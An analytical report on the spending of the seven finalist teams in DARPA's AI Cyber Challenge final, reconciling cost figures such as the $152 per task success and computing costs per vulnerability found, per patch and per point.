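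Atlantis-Multilang and Atlantis-Java sized their machines by dividing the available money among the harnesses. Assuming that the planned 1,500 and 3,000 cores include the eight fixed machines, Atlantis-Multilang would have had about 190 cores for each of FreeRDP's seven harnesses in a delta scan, and about ten for each of nDPI's 55 harnesses in a full scan.

Atlantis-C used up to 15 machines, regardless of the number of harnesses. It gave each machine a fuzzing task for 20 minutes and then decided what to run next, so it could move machines away from harnesses that looked unpromising. In a delta scan, for example, it compiled each harness with and without the change. If the two compiled programs were identical, the harness could not reach the changed code, and Atlantis-C stopped fuzzing it.

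Team Atlanta says it deliberately made the modules this different so that a fault in one would not stop the others. Atlantis-Multilang received half of the bug-finding allowance for both machines and model calls, but Team Atlanta reports that it produced 73% of the submitted PoVs, compared with 15% from Atlantis-C and 12% from Atlantis-Java. The second module on each challenge served partly as a backup, so part of the team's spending went to redundancy.

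Testing a single patch in a large codebase could take minutes or even hours, and took more than ten minutes for the web server nginx. The team therefore kept the number of patching agents small, but its own accounts of the number differ. The team reports six in its blog, while Kim and colleagues describe five machines with one agent each. Zhang and colleagues count eight agents, including two existing open-source ones.

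Atlantis also stopped working on a patch after 30 minutes, which was too short for Wireshark because building the program took most of that time. Zhang and colleagues believe this limit is why Atlantis failed to patch one Wireshark vulnerability that one of its agents could patch in laboratory tests.

The manager enforced the limits on model calls by giving each module its own access key for the challenge. The team set aside $500 for SARIF assessments over the whole round. Of the remaining $49,500, it assigned 37.5% to Atlantis-Multilang, 37.5% to the C and Java modules and 25% to patching. Spread evenly over 55 challenges, that is $900 per challenge, with $337.50 for each of the two bug-finding modules and $225 for patching.

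The table shows the plan by module and provider, with the actual spending in the last row.

| Module | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis-Multilang | $8,839 | $8,839 | $884 | none | $18,563 |
| Atlantis-C | $3,713 | $2,784 | $2,784 | none | $9,281 |
| Atlantis-Java | $3,713 | $2,784 | $2,784 | none | $9,281 |
| Patching | $3,713 | $7,425 | $1,238 | none | $12,375 |
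| SARIF | $75 | $100 | $250 | $75 | $500 |
| Planned total | $20,052 | $21,933 | $7,940 | $75 | $50,000 |
| Actual spending | $6,600 | $20,000 | $2,800 | under $100 | $29,400 |

As with OpenAI, the team spent only about a third of what it had planned for Google. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues break down the actual spending by module, so it is unclear which modules used less than their share. The limits on the keys are unlikely to be the main reason for the $20,600 left over, because unspent money raised the limits for later challenges. The modules probably made fewer or cheaper calls than the team had expected.

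A simpler possible explanation for the unspent Azure money is that the round was shorter than Team Atlanta had budgeted for. The team had planned its $17,000 reserve for shared services to last ten days, and the round lasted just under six. If daily spending on those services was constant, they would have cost about $10,100. The other $6,900 would account for more than half of the $11,100 left in the team's Azure budget.

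### How the other designs affected their teams' bills

Kim and colleagues also give the number of model requests each system made and the amount of text in them. In the table, the average length of a request is the amount of text divided by the number of requests, and the average cost is the team's LLM spend divided by the number of requests. The last column is compute spend divided by 142.7 hours.

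| Team | Model requests | Input tokens per request | Cost per request | Azure cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 697,000 | 5,900 | 4.2 cents | $518 |
| Trail of Bits | 614,000 | 20,900 | 3.4 cents | $130 |
| Theori | 188,000 | 11,100 | 6.1 cents | $142 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 123,000 | 3,400 | 9.9 cents | $443 |
| Shellphish | 301,000 | 15,600 | 1.0 cents | $385 |
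| 42-b3yond-6ug | 38,000 | 2,600 | 2.9 cents | $271 |
| Lacrosse | 71,000 | 3,500 | 0.9 cents | $50 |

The requests total about 2.03 million, compared with 1.9 million on the prize ceremony slides. Zhang and colleagues warn that the organisers' logs of token use are incomplete and show only a minimum, so small differences in the table mean little.

The table shows that Buttercup made 614,000 requests at an average of 3.4 cents each, slightly below the average for all seven systems and well under the 21-cent maximum implied by its team's own count. Buttercup's model bill was high because it made so many requests and sent so much text with each one. It accounted for more than half of all input tokens in the competition.

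Most of that money probably went on finding vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits' slides list OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the preferred model for writing patches, but the company spent only about $600 with OpenAI. The slides describe the search for vulnerabilities as the most expensive of the tasks in which models write test inputs, because the models explore the code thoroughly and test hypotheses about it. On Azure, Buttercup's fuzzing workers ran short sessions on whichever harnesses were active, so one pool of workers could serve several challenges. This may have helped keep the Azure bill down, although Buttercup also stopped early.

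RoboDuck started with a static analyser that reported thousands of possible bugs, nearly all of them false. To avoid paying for a long investigation of each one, it first prompted a model for a one-word yes or no and used the model's confidence in that answer to discard weak candidates. Only the rest went to agents, which made many calls each. Theori's team leader, Tyler Nighswander, told reporters that RoboDuck would still function without its non-AI part, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Even so, 64% of Theori's spending went on Azure, since a system led by models still has to build and run large programs.

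FuzzingBrain is a stronger example of the same thing. Its 23 strategies were separate scripts: 12 for full scans, eight for delta scans, two for SARIF reports and one for challenges without harnesses. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison written shortly before the results, says that the system ran thousands of agents at once and produced about 90% of its PoVs through direct reasoning by models. But the team spent 84% of its money on Azure, and its 123,000 requests average only about 2,600 per scored challenge. Either many of the agents made very few model calls, or the logs missed a large share of the calls. FuzzingBrain also had the highest cost per request, probably partly because one of its three most used models was Claude Opus 4, which is large and expensive.

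Shellphish spent $54,900, or 95% of its total, on the machines that ran Artiphishell's 53 components. One component, Grammar Guy, used language models to work out the input formats a program accepts and refined its description of them as fuzzing progressed. Trail of Bits and lkmidas both describe Grammar Guy as a heavy user of the model budget, which is hard to reconcile with Shellphish's model bill of $2,900.

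Artiphishell sent 4.7 billion input tokens, more than Atlantis, but its bill was a tenth the size. Much of this text may have been repeated, which could explain the difference because providers can charge less for text that a model has recently processed. The spending record may also be incomplete. No source establishes the reason.

BugBuster made the fewest requests because it used its models little until the fuzzers had found crashes. The models wrote starting inputs at the beginning, then mainly patched crashes that the system had already checked and grouped. The fuzzers and the programs that checked their crashes ran as many parallel copies on 32-core machines, and the number of copies rose and fell with the number of open challenges. This explains why its team, 42-b3yond-6ug, spent $38,700 on Azure and only $1,100 on models.

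Lacrosse used a central scheduler and a group of identical workers that could each take any job. Its three most-used models included two small ones, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, and its requests cost less than a cent each on average. The total bill is a poor measure of how economical this design was, because the system crashed.

Much less information is available about how many machines these six systems used. Zhang and colleagues give no machine or core counts for any team. Trail of Bits puts Lacrosse at 300 to 500 fuzzing agents and describes its own system as similar in scale. An agent here is a running program, and one machine can run many of them. The numbers for Lacrosse and FuzzingBrain are Trail of Bits' best guesses from podcast interviews, made before it had seen the other teams' code.

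lkmidas gives the size of BugBuster's machines but not how many there were. At Team Atlanta's planned price of 7 cents per core-hour, $38,700 would have paid for about 120 machines with 32 cores each for the whole round. The real number would have been higher at busy times and lower at quiet ones. The deployment settings in the teams' released code may allow a better estimate.

### Systems that stopped before the end

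The organisers' logs for Buttercup stop after the third phase, and those for RoboDuck stop after the fourth. Both systems also stopped scoring at those points, so a breakdown is much more likely than a gap in the records. The missing logs alone would be weak evidence of an outage, because teams chose which logs to upload. Zhang and colleagues do not say what went wrong in either case.

Buttercup had crashed before, in the second exhibition round, after three of 18 challenges because one component could not handle a long file name. Trail of Bits later reran the same challenges, and the system succeeded on all of them.

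Most of the planted vulnerabilities had already appeared when these systems stopped. The survey's tables place four of the 63 in the first phase, 43 in the second and seven in the third. That leaves nine that appeared after Buttercup stopped and eight after RoboDuck stopped. Six of the 13 SARIF reports also came later.

The count is somewhat uncertain because the survey's tables put the challenges based on shadowsocks-libev and systemd in the second phase, but one passage puts them in the third or later. Those two codebases contain nine planted vulnerabilities, so Buttercup could have missed as many as 18.

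Many of the late vulnerabilities were also easy to find. Zhang and colleagues note that the organisers designed the Wireshark challenges mainly to test patching and the sorting of duplicate crashes, and that ordinary fuzzing could find most of their vulnerabilities. A simpler system that was still running could have collected those points.

Lacrosse exhausted its resources by producing about 1,200 PoVs for a vulnerability it had already proved. Duplicates carried no penalty, so they hurt Lacrosse only by using up machine capacity. Lacrosse received credit for one PoV and one patch in the whole round.

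Wireshark caused similar trouble for other systems, some of which ran out of disk space or memory when they built its 47 harnesses. Each harness is about 455 MB, for a total of more than 20 GB. RoboDuck may have had problems with these challenges even before it went silent.

Atlantis kept running through all seven phases, but it failed on both challenges based on Apache POI, which contained seven planted vulnerabilities. The fault did not spread to other challenges because each had its own manager and machines. This separation required at least eight machines for each open challenge, which is one reason Atlantis was the most expensive system as well as the most reliable.

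### The 45-minute average

Carney's slides give an average time to patch of 45 minutes in the final, down from two hours in the semifinal. On its results page, DARPA says teams "submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes". Neither source gives the starting point, which could be when the challenge opened, when the system found the vulnerability or when it began to write the patch.

The scores make the first possibility unlikely. The seven teams earned 534.2 points for patches before the accuracy multiplier, and the submission counts in the survey by Zhang and colleagues imply 99 accurate patches. That is 5.4 points per patch, or 90% of the full six. A patch's value falls from 100% to 50% over the window, so teams submitted these patches, on average, after about 20% of the window had passed. That is 72 minutes in a delta scan and nearly two and a half hours in a full scan, so the average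 would be well above 45 minutes even if all 99 patches had come from delta scans.

DARPA may have measured the 45 minutes from the moment a system had a PoV. Its average may instead include early patches that systems later replaced, since only the last submission for a vulnerability counted towards the score. Either way, the 45 minutes would leave out part of the time between receiving the code and submitting the patch that counted. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible for the competition, began to say in a DARPA podcast that it took 45 minutes "to find" a vulnerability, then corrected herself to "to patch".

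Some teams also delayed their patches deliberately. Artiphishell waited at least an hour before submitting patches so it could choose the smallest set that fixed everything it had found. For patches without a PoV, RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes, FuzzingBrain waited until half the window had passed, and Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. An average that includes these waits partly reflects the teams' caution.

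The figure is even less informative about how long software stays vulnerable in practice. Infosecurity Magazine reports it alongside a statement by Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H that patching a vulnerability in healthcare takes 491 days on average. The 45 minutes end when a system submits a patch, before any maintainer has reviewed it or any hospital has installed it.

Team Atlanta planned to use about 3,000 cores for a delta scan. In 45 minutes, they would use 2,250 core-hours, which is as much computing as a single core would do in about three months.

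## The figure of $152 per successful task

The best-known cost figure from the final is about $152, which DARPA defined as the average cost of a "task success". A system could have several task successes for one vulnerability. Some news reports gave the figure as the price of a complete repair, which cannot be right given the spending data. The figure is also hard to reproduce under DARPA's own definition, because the teams' total spending divided by their accurate submissions is about $833.

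### How the wording changed

At the prize ceremony on 8 August 2025, Carney showed a slide headed "Cost per task success", with "PoV, Patch, SARIF, or a Bundle" in brackets. At $152 each, the four successes available for the FreeRDP overflow would cost $608.

On its results page, published the same day, DARPA left out the word "success" and gave $152 as the "average cost per competition task". This changed the meaning, because DARPA's scoring guide already used "task" for a challenge sent to a system, with its own deadline. lkmidas uses the word in the same way. The results page also mentions three teams that scored on "three different challenge tasks" within a minute. Anyone who knew the rules could therefore take $152 to be the cost of working on a whole codebase for up to 12 hours. ARPA-H, the co-organiser, repeated DARPA's wording in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s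 health care*.

News reports went in different directions:

| Source | What $152 paid for |
|---|---|
| Carney's slide | A task success: a PoV, patch, SARIF assessment or bundle |
| DARPA's results page, ARPA-H | A competition task |
| Nextgov | A successfully completed competition task |
| Axios | A competition task |
| Infosecurity Magazine | A fix (subheading); completion of a task (text) |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | Finding and patching a vulnerability |

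Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* kept the idea of success, but its phrase "successfully completed" still makes a task sound like a whole challenge. The Axios wording comes from Sabin (2025), in *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, a newsletter sent on the day of the ceremony.

An Infosecurity Magazine article gives $152 as the cost per patch in its subheading ("at $152 Per Fix"), but as the unit cost of completing a task in the text below.

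The largest change is in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, which paraphrases Carney as saying that finding and patching a vulnerability cost $152 on average. The change could be the reporter's or Carney's own. An error by the reporter is quite possible, because the same article reports that the systems patched 43% of the planted vulnerabilities, when 43 is the number they patched and Carney's slides give the share as 61%.

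DARPA later returned to wording close to the original. In *AIxCC* (2025), a DARPA podcast episode released that September, Kathleen Fisher gives the cost as "$152 per successful task". But she says this right after describing how quickly the systems patched vulnerabilities, so a listener could easily take a successful task to mean a patched vulnerability.

### Testing each meaning

If the $152 figure covers all of the teams' $359,000 in spending, DARPA must have counted roughly 2,360 successful tasks, however it defined them.

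There were far too few complete repairs to explain the figure of $152 per successful task. The seven teams submitted only 99 accurate patches, even counting different teams' patches for the same vulnerability separately. At $152 each, those patches would have cost about $15,000, or 4% of what the teams spent.

The $152 figure is not the average cost per challenge either. Seven teams each received 53 challenges, and dividing the total spending by the resulting 371 gives about $970. Leaving out the five unscored challenges raises the average to about $1,070. Some systems stopped before the end, so the average for challenges that systems actually worked on was higher still.

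The remaining definition is the slide's own. The table divides each team's total spend by its number of accurate submissions, calculated from the submission totals and accuracy rates in the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | All successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | 6 | 35 | 115 | $898 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | 1 | 19 | 67 | $591 |
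| Theori | 34 | 20 | 5 | 17 | 76 | $418 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 | 7 | 8 | 57 | $1,323 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 55 | $1,051 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 58 | $686 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | $2,600 |
| All seven | 203 | 99 | 38 | 91 | 431 | $825 |

(The survey's SARIF totals and accuracy rates do not quite agree for three teams. Carney's scores settle the matter, because a correct assessment earned at most one point. Theori's 4.97 points, for example, required at least five correct assessments.)

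The average cost per success for all seven teams is $825 using the survey's spending figures and $833 using the slightly higher total on Carney's slides, both more than five times $152. No other way of averaging the seven team figures could produce $152, because the lowest of them, Theori's, is $418. Counting inaccurate submissions as successes would lower the average only to about $610, since the survey lists 590 accurate and inaccurate submissions combined.

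### The likeliest explanation

The organisers probably counted duplicate PoVs, meaning further inputs that exposed a vulnerability the same system had already proved. This is an inference from the numbers and the rules, and DARPA has not confirmed it.

DARPA's figure implies 2,360 successes, about 1,930 more than the 431 in the table. The missing successes could be among the duplicates, which Zhang and colleagues leave out of their totals. Of the kinds of submission that did not affect accuracy, only a duplicate PoV could reasonably count as a success, because it does what a PoV is supposed to do.

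The organisers' procedure would also have made it easy to count duplicates. Their server automatically checked whether each PoV caused a crash. They waited until after the round to work out which PoVs exposed the same vulnerability. A count based on the automatic checks would therefore include every working duplicate as a separate success.

Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 PoVs for one vulnerability before it crashed, and these could account for over 60% of the missing successes. Duplicates from the other six teams would then have to account for the remaining 730 or so, which is between three and four for each of their 202 accurate PoVs.

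That is plausible, because the rules made it safer to submit a possible duplicate than to discard it. Only the last PoV for a vulnerability counted, so a team that submitted a duplicate an hour after the original in a delta scan lost a sixth of a point, plus a small part of any bundle score. A team that discarded a PoV for a different vulnerability lost at least a full point. lkmidas recalls that BugBuster's team tried two more aggressive ways of recognising duplicates, but both merged separate bugs. The team went back to a cautious method that compared only the place and type of each crash. Zhang and colleagues report that other systems made the same mistake in the networking program shadowsocks-libev, treating five planted overflows in one function as a single vulnerability.

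This explanation assumes that Lacrosse submitted the 1,200 PoVs, but Zhang and colleagues write only that it generated them. If few of them reached the organisers, the other teams would have needed to submit more than nine duplicates for each accurate PoV, which is much harder to believe because every system tried to filter out duplicates. Carney gave Lacrosse an award for a PoV success rate above 95%, which would be odd for a system with a single PoV and makes more sense if the organisers had recorded many submissions from Lacrosse. But every team received awards of this sort, so the evidence is slight.

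If the explanation is right, a malfunction lowered the figure for the whole field. Without Lacrosse's 1,200 duplicates, the same calculation would give about $310 per success. With them, Lacrosse, which finished last with 9.6 points, would appear to have spent about $6.50 per success.

DARPA may instead have divided only the spending on language models, which was $82,000 according to the slides. At $152 each, that comes to about 540 successes. This is more than the 431 accurate submissions but fewer than the 590 accurate and inaccurate submissions combined, so a somewhat looser definition of success could produce the figure without counting any duplicates. In that case, $152 would leave out more than three-quarters of what the teams spent.

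The wording makes this less likely. Carney's slides present total spending as computing plus language models immediately before the slide with the $152, and DARPA's results page says that teams "spent" this amount, without mentioning a narrower measure. A looser count would also need to include unsuccessful patches or bundles but exclude duplicate PoVs, and there is no obvious reason to count that way.

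The slides, the results page, the scoring guide and the survey do not give a formula for the figure, which would settle the question. The organisers have released the software that calculated the scores, which AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* describes as a system for processing the competition's event logs. With those logs, someone could count each team's PoVs that passed the automatic check, including duplicates the organisers later removed. A total of about 2,360 successes would confirm the explanation.

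### Theori's $151 per point

The table that Trail of Bits published the day after the ceremony lists Theori's cost per competition point as $151. This does not support DARPA's figure of $152, which is per successful task, though the similarity makes it easy to think so. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* (2025) gives the two numbers in consecutive sentences and then compares both with the labour cost of fixing a vulnerability.

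The $151 is Theori's spending, $31,800, divided by its final score of 210.7 points. That score reflects the type, speed and accuracy of the team's submissions, whereas DARPA's $152 covers seven teams and gives every success the same weight. Theori averaged about 2.8 points per accurate submission, which puts its spending at $418 per success. For the whole field, the cost per point is nearly twice Theori's, so the match with $152 is a coincidence.

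### Which statements are accurate

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task success, counting each PoV, patch, SARIF assessment and bundle separately. The attribution to DARPA matters because calculations from the published submission counts do not give the same figure.

"$152 per competition task" is misleading without that definition, and wrong if a task means a challenge. "$152 per fix" and "$152 to find and patch a vulnerability" are wrong under any count of the teams' patches. For a cost per success that others can check, the better figure is about $830, with a note that it covers only accurate submissions and that one vulnerability can account for several of them.

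## Cost per vulnerability found, per patch and per point

The finalists spent about $1,750 for each vulnerability that a team found and about $3,590 for each patch that the organisers accepted. If each planted vulnerability is counted only once, however many teams found or patched it, the cost rises to about $6,600 for each one found and $8,300 for each one patched. Total spending is almost the same in all four calculations, so the differences come from what is counted.

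### What each ratio divides

A team find is a vulnerability that one team proved with an accurate PoV. A team's cost per find is its total spend divided by its number of finds. Its cost per accepted patch is the same spend divided by the number of patches that the organisers counted as accurate, and its cost per point is that spend divided by its final score. The cost per distinct vulnerability is the combined spend of all seven teams divided by the number of different vulnerabilities that at least one team found, or that at least one team patched.

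Trail of Bits published the cost per point for all seven teams. No source publishes the other three ratios, but they can be calculated from the spending and submission figures in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. Theori, for example, had 55 counted PoVs at 61.8% accuracy and 63 counted patches at 31.7%, which works out to 34 vulnerabilities found and 20 patches accepted.

Two teams' own counts support this method. Trail of Bits reports 28 vulnerabilities and 19 patches, and All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain (2025) reports 28 and 14, exactly as the survey's figures imply. The Fuzzing Brain team says six of its 28 were zero-days (real, previously unknown flaws), so teams' totals include real flaws as well as planted ones. Without those six, the team's cost per vulnerability found would rise from $2,690 to $3,430.

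The cost per accepted patch can overstate what a team paid per vulnerability fixed, because a patch that fixes several vulnerabilities counts only once. In shadowsocks-libev, for example, some systems fixed all five planted overflows with one patch. From each team's working patches, the organisers credited the smallest set that together fixed everything the team had fixed, and counted the rest as inaccurate.

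| Team | Total spend | Finds | Accepted patches | Cost per find | Cost per patch | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | 43 | 31 | $2,400 | $3,330 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | 28 | 19 | $1,410 | $2,080 | $181 |
| Theori | $31,800 | 34 | 20 | $935 | $1,590 | $151 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | 28 | 14 | $2,690 | $5,390 | $490 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | 28 | 11 | $2,060 | $5,250 | $425 |
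| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | 41 | 3 | $970 | $13,270 | $379 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | 1 | 1 | $7,800 | $7,800 | $813 |
| All seven | $355,400 | 203 | 99 | $1,750 | $3,590 | $290 |

(The costs per point are the ones Trail of Bits published, except for Lacrosse, where the company's total was wrong, and for the field as a whole, which the company did not give.)

### How the ranking changes

Theori spent the least per vulnerability found, per patch and per point, but its lead over the next team varies considerably. It spent only about $35 less per vulnerability than 42-b3yond-6ug. The organisers rejected four of the 45 PoVs that counted towards 42-b3yond-6ug's accuracy. If they had accepted two of those four as new finds, the team would have had 43 finds at about $926 each, the lowest cost per vulnerability of any team.

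Ranked by cost per patch, 42-b3yond-6ug falls from second place to last, because a bug in its submission software left it with three accepted patches. According to lkmidas, the team wrote two new components for this software after the organisers announced their final rulings on duplicates and accuracy, following the third exhibition round. One component tested each patch against the crashes behind other patches, to see whether two patches fixed the same bug, and the other chose which patches to submit. The team finished them very close to the deadline, and lkmidas calls testing them "a nightmare".

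42-b3yond-6ug's system had probably spent the money on patches that never earned credit, so $13,270 is a poor measure of what it cost to produce a patch. The other six teams together had 59 accepted patches for every 100 vulnerabilities they found. At that rate, 42-b3yond-6ug would have had 24 patches at about $1,660 each, the lowest cost after Theori's.

Three teams each found 28 vulnerabilities, though not all the same ones. Trail of Bits spent $39,600, Shellphish $57,800 and Fuzzing Brain $75,400. Trail of Bits spent less partly because its system stopped early. Fuzzing Brain's cost was mostly computing. The team says it ran about 100 virtual machines with 32 to 192 cores each, and that it found most vulnerabilities within the first 30 minutes of analysis. The analysis windows lasted six or 12 hours, so much of the machine time probably came after most of the finds. Its average of $2,690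 per find therefore does not show what one more find would have cost.

Unlike 42-b3yond-6ug, Team Atlanta ranks better on cost per patch and per point (third on both) than on cost per vulnerability found (fifth), because it patched and bundled more of what it found. It earned 9.1 points per vulnerability found, compared with 6.2 for Theori and 2.6 for 42-b3yond-6ug. The cost per point also includes the accuracy penalty, without which Theori would have paid $140 per point.

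Lacrosse's figures rest on one find and one patch. A second find would have halved its cost per find.

### Patch accuracy and the "Thrifty" award

Of the 202 patches that counted towards accuracy, the organisers accepted 99, or 49%. The rates for individual teams ran from 23% to 100%.

| Team | Counted patches | Accepted | Accuracy | Cost per counted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% | $2,790 |
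| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% | $1,650 |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% | $505 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% | $1,260 |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% | $5,250 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | $9,950 |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | $2,600 |
| All seven | 202 | 99 | 49.0% | $1,760 |

Surplus working patches also lowered the rate, so a low rate does not mean that all the other patches failed. Fuzzing Brain was likely to submit surplus patches because its rules allowed up to five patches based on a PoV and three more without one for the same vulnerability, although only one could normally earn credit. The rates leave out patches that broke a functional test, which makes them higher.

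Shellphish had a perfect record on few patches. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to look for remaining crashes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the record partly to this filtering and partly to the particular challenges the team happened to patch. At most 11 of the 28 vulnerabilities Shellphish found received an accepted patch, so its cost per patch was more than three times Theori's.

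At the prize ceremony, DARPA gave Theori its "Thrifty" award, defined on Carney's slide as "Least $$ spent per vuln patched". DARPA published no amounts with the award, but the table is consistent with it. Theori spent $1,590 per accepted patch, 24% less than Trail of Bits, which spent the second-lowest amount per patch.

Theori's position as the team with the lowest cost per patch does not depend on a few borderline decisions. If the organisers had accepted all 24 of Trail of Bits' counted patches, that team would still have paid $1,650 each. Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches produced without a PoV. Team Atlanta's own system could also have submitted patches this way, but the team decided against it. Without those three patches, Theori would have paid about $1,870 per patch, still less than any other team actually paid.

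The award does not account for Theori's incorrect patches. Theori submitted about three counted patches for every one the organisers accepted, while Team Atlanta submitted 1.2 per accepted patch. In the competition, software identified the correct patches at no charge to the teams.

### One bill for finding and patching

The cost per vulnerability found ($1,750) and the cost per patch ($3,590) are both calculated from everything the teams spent, on both finding and patching. Adding them to get the cost of finding and fixing a vulnerability would therefore count the same money twice. Since nearly every patch began with a find, the $3,590 already includes the cost of finding the vulnerability, along with the cost of finds that the teams never patched.

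No team has published separate figures for what it actually spent on finding vulnerabilities and on patching them. Kim and colleagues describe Team Atlanta's planned budget, which allows a rough split. If actual spending followed the plan's proportions, patching cost about $7,300 in model calls and $4,200 in computing. That is roughly $370 per accepted patch, compared with $3,330 if all the team's spending is counted. The estimate leaves out shared services, including the team's own model for patching, so the true figure was somewhat higher, but most of the money still went on looking for vulnerabilities.

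Laboratory tests by Zhang and colleagues support the same conclusion. They gave two patching agents a working PoV and a crash report for each of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, and ran each agent three times per vulnerability. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, correctly patched 33 for $119.53 in model calls, or $3.62 per vulnerability patched. MultiRetrieval, a simple agent taken from Atlantis, correctly patched 31 for $221.69, or $7.15 each.

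These amounts leave out computing and two person-weeks of checking. In that checking, reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches and 26 of the 57 MultiRetrieval patches that had passed every automatic test. At Team Atlanta's planned rate per core-hour, the researchers' fuzzing experiment would have cost about $620, or $18 for each vulnerability it found.

The finalists had a much harder task because they also had to search code with no planted vulnerabilities. According to the survey's text, eight of the 48 scored challenges had none, but its tables list 12. If every challenge cost the same, the teams spent about $90,000 on those 12. Only two of the 25 zero-days in the survey came from those challenges.

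Buttercup's two repairs in the first exhibition round cost about $500 each. The team's cost per accepted patch in the scored round was about four times as high.

### Distinct vulnerabilities and the disputed counts

The seven teams worked separately and often found the same vulnerabilities. Their finds add up to 203 but cover only 79 distinct vulnerabilities (the 54 planted ones and the survey's 25 zero-days), so between two and three teams found each one on average. Dividing total spending by the distinct count shows what it cost this group of systems to clear the planted vulnerabilities, including the duplicated work. Carney's total of $359,000 comes to $6,650 for each of the 54 planted vulnerabilities the teams found and $8,350 for each of the 43 they patched. The survey's slightly lower total makes both figures about 1% lower.

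The cost per vulnerability patched is only about a quarter higher than the cost per vulnerability found when each vulnerability is counted once, but it is twice as high when each team's finds and patches are counted separately. In the first count, a vulnerability is considered patched if any of the seven teams fixed it. Together, the teams patched 43 of the 54 planted vulnerabilities they found, or 80%, although no team with more than one find came close to that rate.

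The published counts disagree on three other points. The table divides $359,000 by each version.

| Divisor | Count on Carney's slides | Count in later sources | Cost on the slides' count | Cost on the later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities found | 54 | 54 | $6,650 | $6,650 |
| Planted vulnerabilities patched | 43 | 43 | $8,350 | $8,350 |
| All planted vulnerabilities, found or not | 70 | 63 | $5,130 | $5,700 |
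| Challenges | 53 | 48 | $6,770 | $7,480 |
| Zero-days alone | 18 | 25 | $19,940 | $14,360 |
| Planted vulnerabilities and zero-days found | 72 | 79 | $4,990 | $4,540 |
| Planted vulnerabilities and zero-days patched | 54 | 55 | $6,650 | $6,530 |

DARPA's correction of the number of planted vulnerabilities from 70 to 63 does not change the cost per vulnerability found, because the teams still found 54. It only raises the success rates, from 77% to 86% for finding and from 61% to 68% for patching. DARPA also states on its page that the teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified, but 68% is the share of all 63 planted vulnerabilities. News reports from August 2025 and DARPA's podcast use the old total of 70.

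DARPA does not explain what happened to the other seven vulnerabilities. They may have been in the five unscored challenges. Carney's slides list 70 vulnerabilities, 28 codebases and 53 challenges. The survey lists 24 codebases, and the unscored challenges add four more to make 28, because one of the five used a codebase already on the list. No system could have proved a vulnerability in those challenges without a harness, which would explain why the correction did not change the number of vulnerabilities found.

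The survey's later analysis also supports the figure of 43 patched. Claude Code and MultiRetrieval together patched 36 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities in the laboratory. The finalists patched 27 of those 36, plus 16 that neither agent could, which again makes 43. Team Atlanta's number of finds is also 43, but that is a separate count. Kim and colleagues divide those 43 finds by 70 and report 61% coverage, but the finds probably include real flaws as well as planted ones. Team Atlanta counts six real flaws as its own, which would leave 37 of the 63 planted ones, or 59%.

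The better divisor for the cost per challenge is 48 when counting only scored work, and 53 when counting everything the systems received. The choice changes the cost per challenge by about 10% and does not affect the cost per vulnerability. Fuzzing Brain and lkmidas both give 60 challenges, which makes it more likely that this number came from the organisers' advance notice.

The number of zero-days is the least certain figure. Carney's slides gave 18, six in C and 12 in Java, with a note that more information would follow once the maintainers had been told. The survey lists 25, ten in C and 15 in Java, of which the teams patched 12. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which helped report the flaws to maintainers, and writes in *Hack to the Future* that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues. Adding 27 zero-days instead of 25 to the planted vulnerabilities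 the teams found would lower the cost per vulnerability only from $4,540 to $4,430.

A stricter definition has a larger effect. Some of the 27 were not security problems by the projects' own standards. The maintainers of Apache POI, for example, tell users to expect any type of exception when the library processes documents, so they don't consider such a crash a vulnerability. The maintainers of other projects had fixed some of the issues before anyone reported them. Woeste names six affected projects, which account for ten of the survey's 25 zero-days. Counting just those ten with the 54 planted vulnerabilities gives $5,610 per distinct vulnerability, about 24% more than counting all 25.

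## Costs the published totals leave out

The seven teams' total of about $355,000 covers Azure machines and commercial model calls during the 142.7-hour scored round. Under the rules, the organisers calculated model spending from logs that the systems submitted, so that part may be too low. The total leaves out a year of development, three exhibition rounds and a good deal of work by people outside the teams.

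### How the organisers measured spending

The Azure figures are probably accurate. The organisers paid for each team's subscription, so they would have had Microsoft's bill regardless of what the team's system logged.

Model calls were harder to track because DARPA's scoring guide had the organisers rely on the systems' telemetry. The model providers presumably kept records of calls made with the organisers' access keys, but it is unclear whether anyone compared the two.

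Zhang and colleagues also don't say which of these records their published dollar amounts come from, though the token counts in the same appendix come from the incomplete logs. Given DARPA's rule, the dollar amounts probably come from telemetry too, but they could come from the providers' bills.

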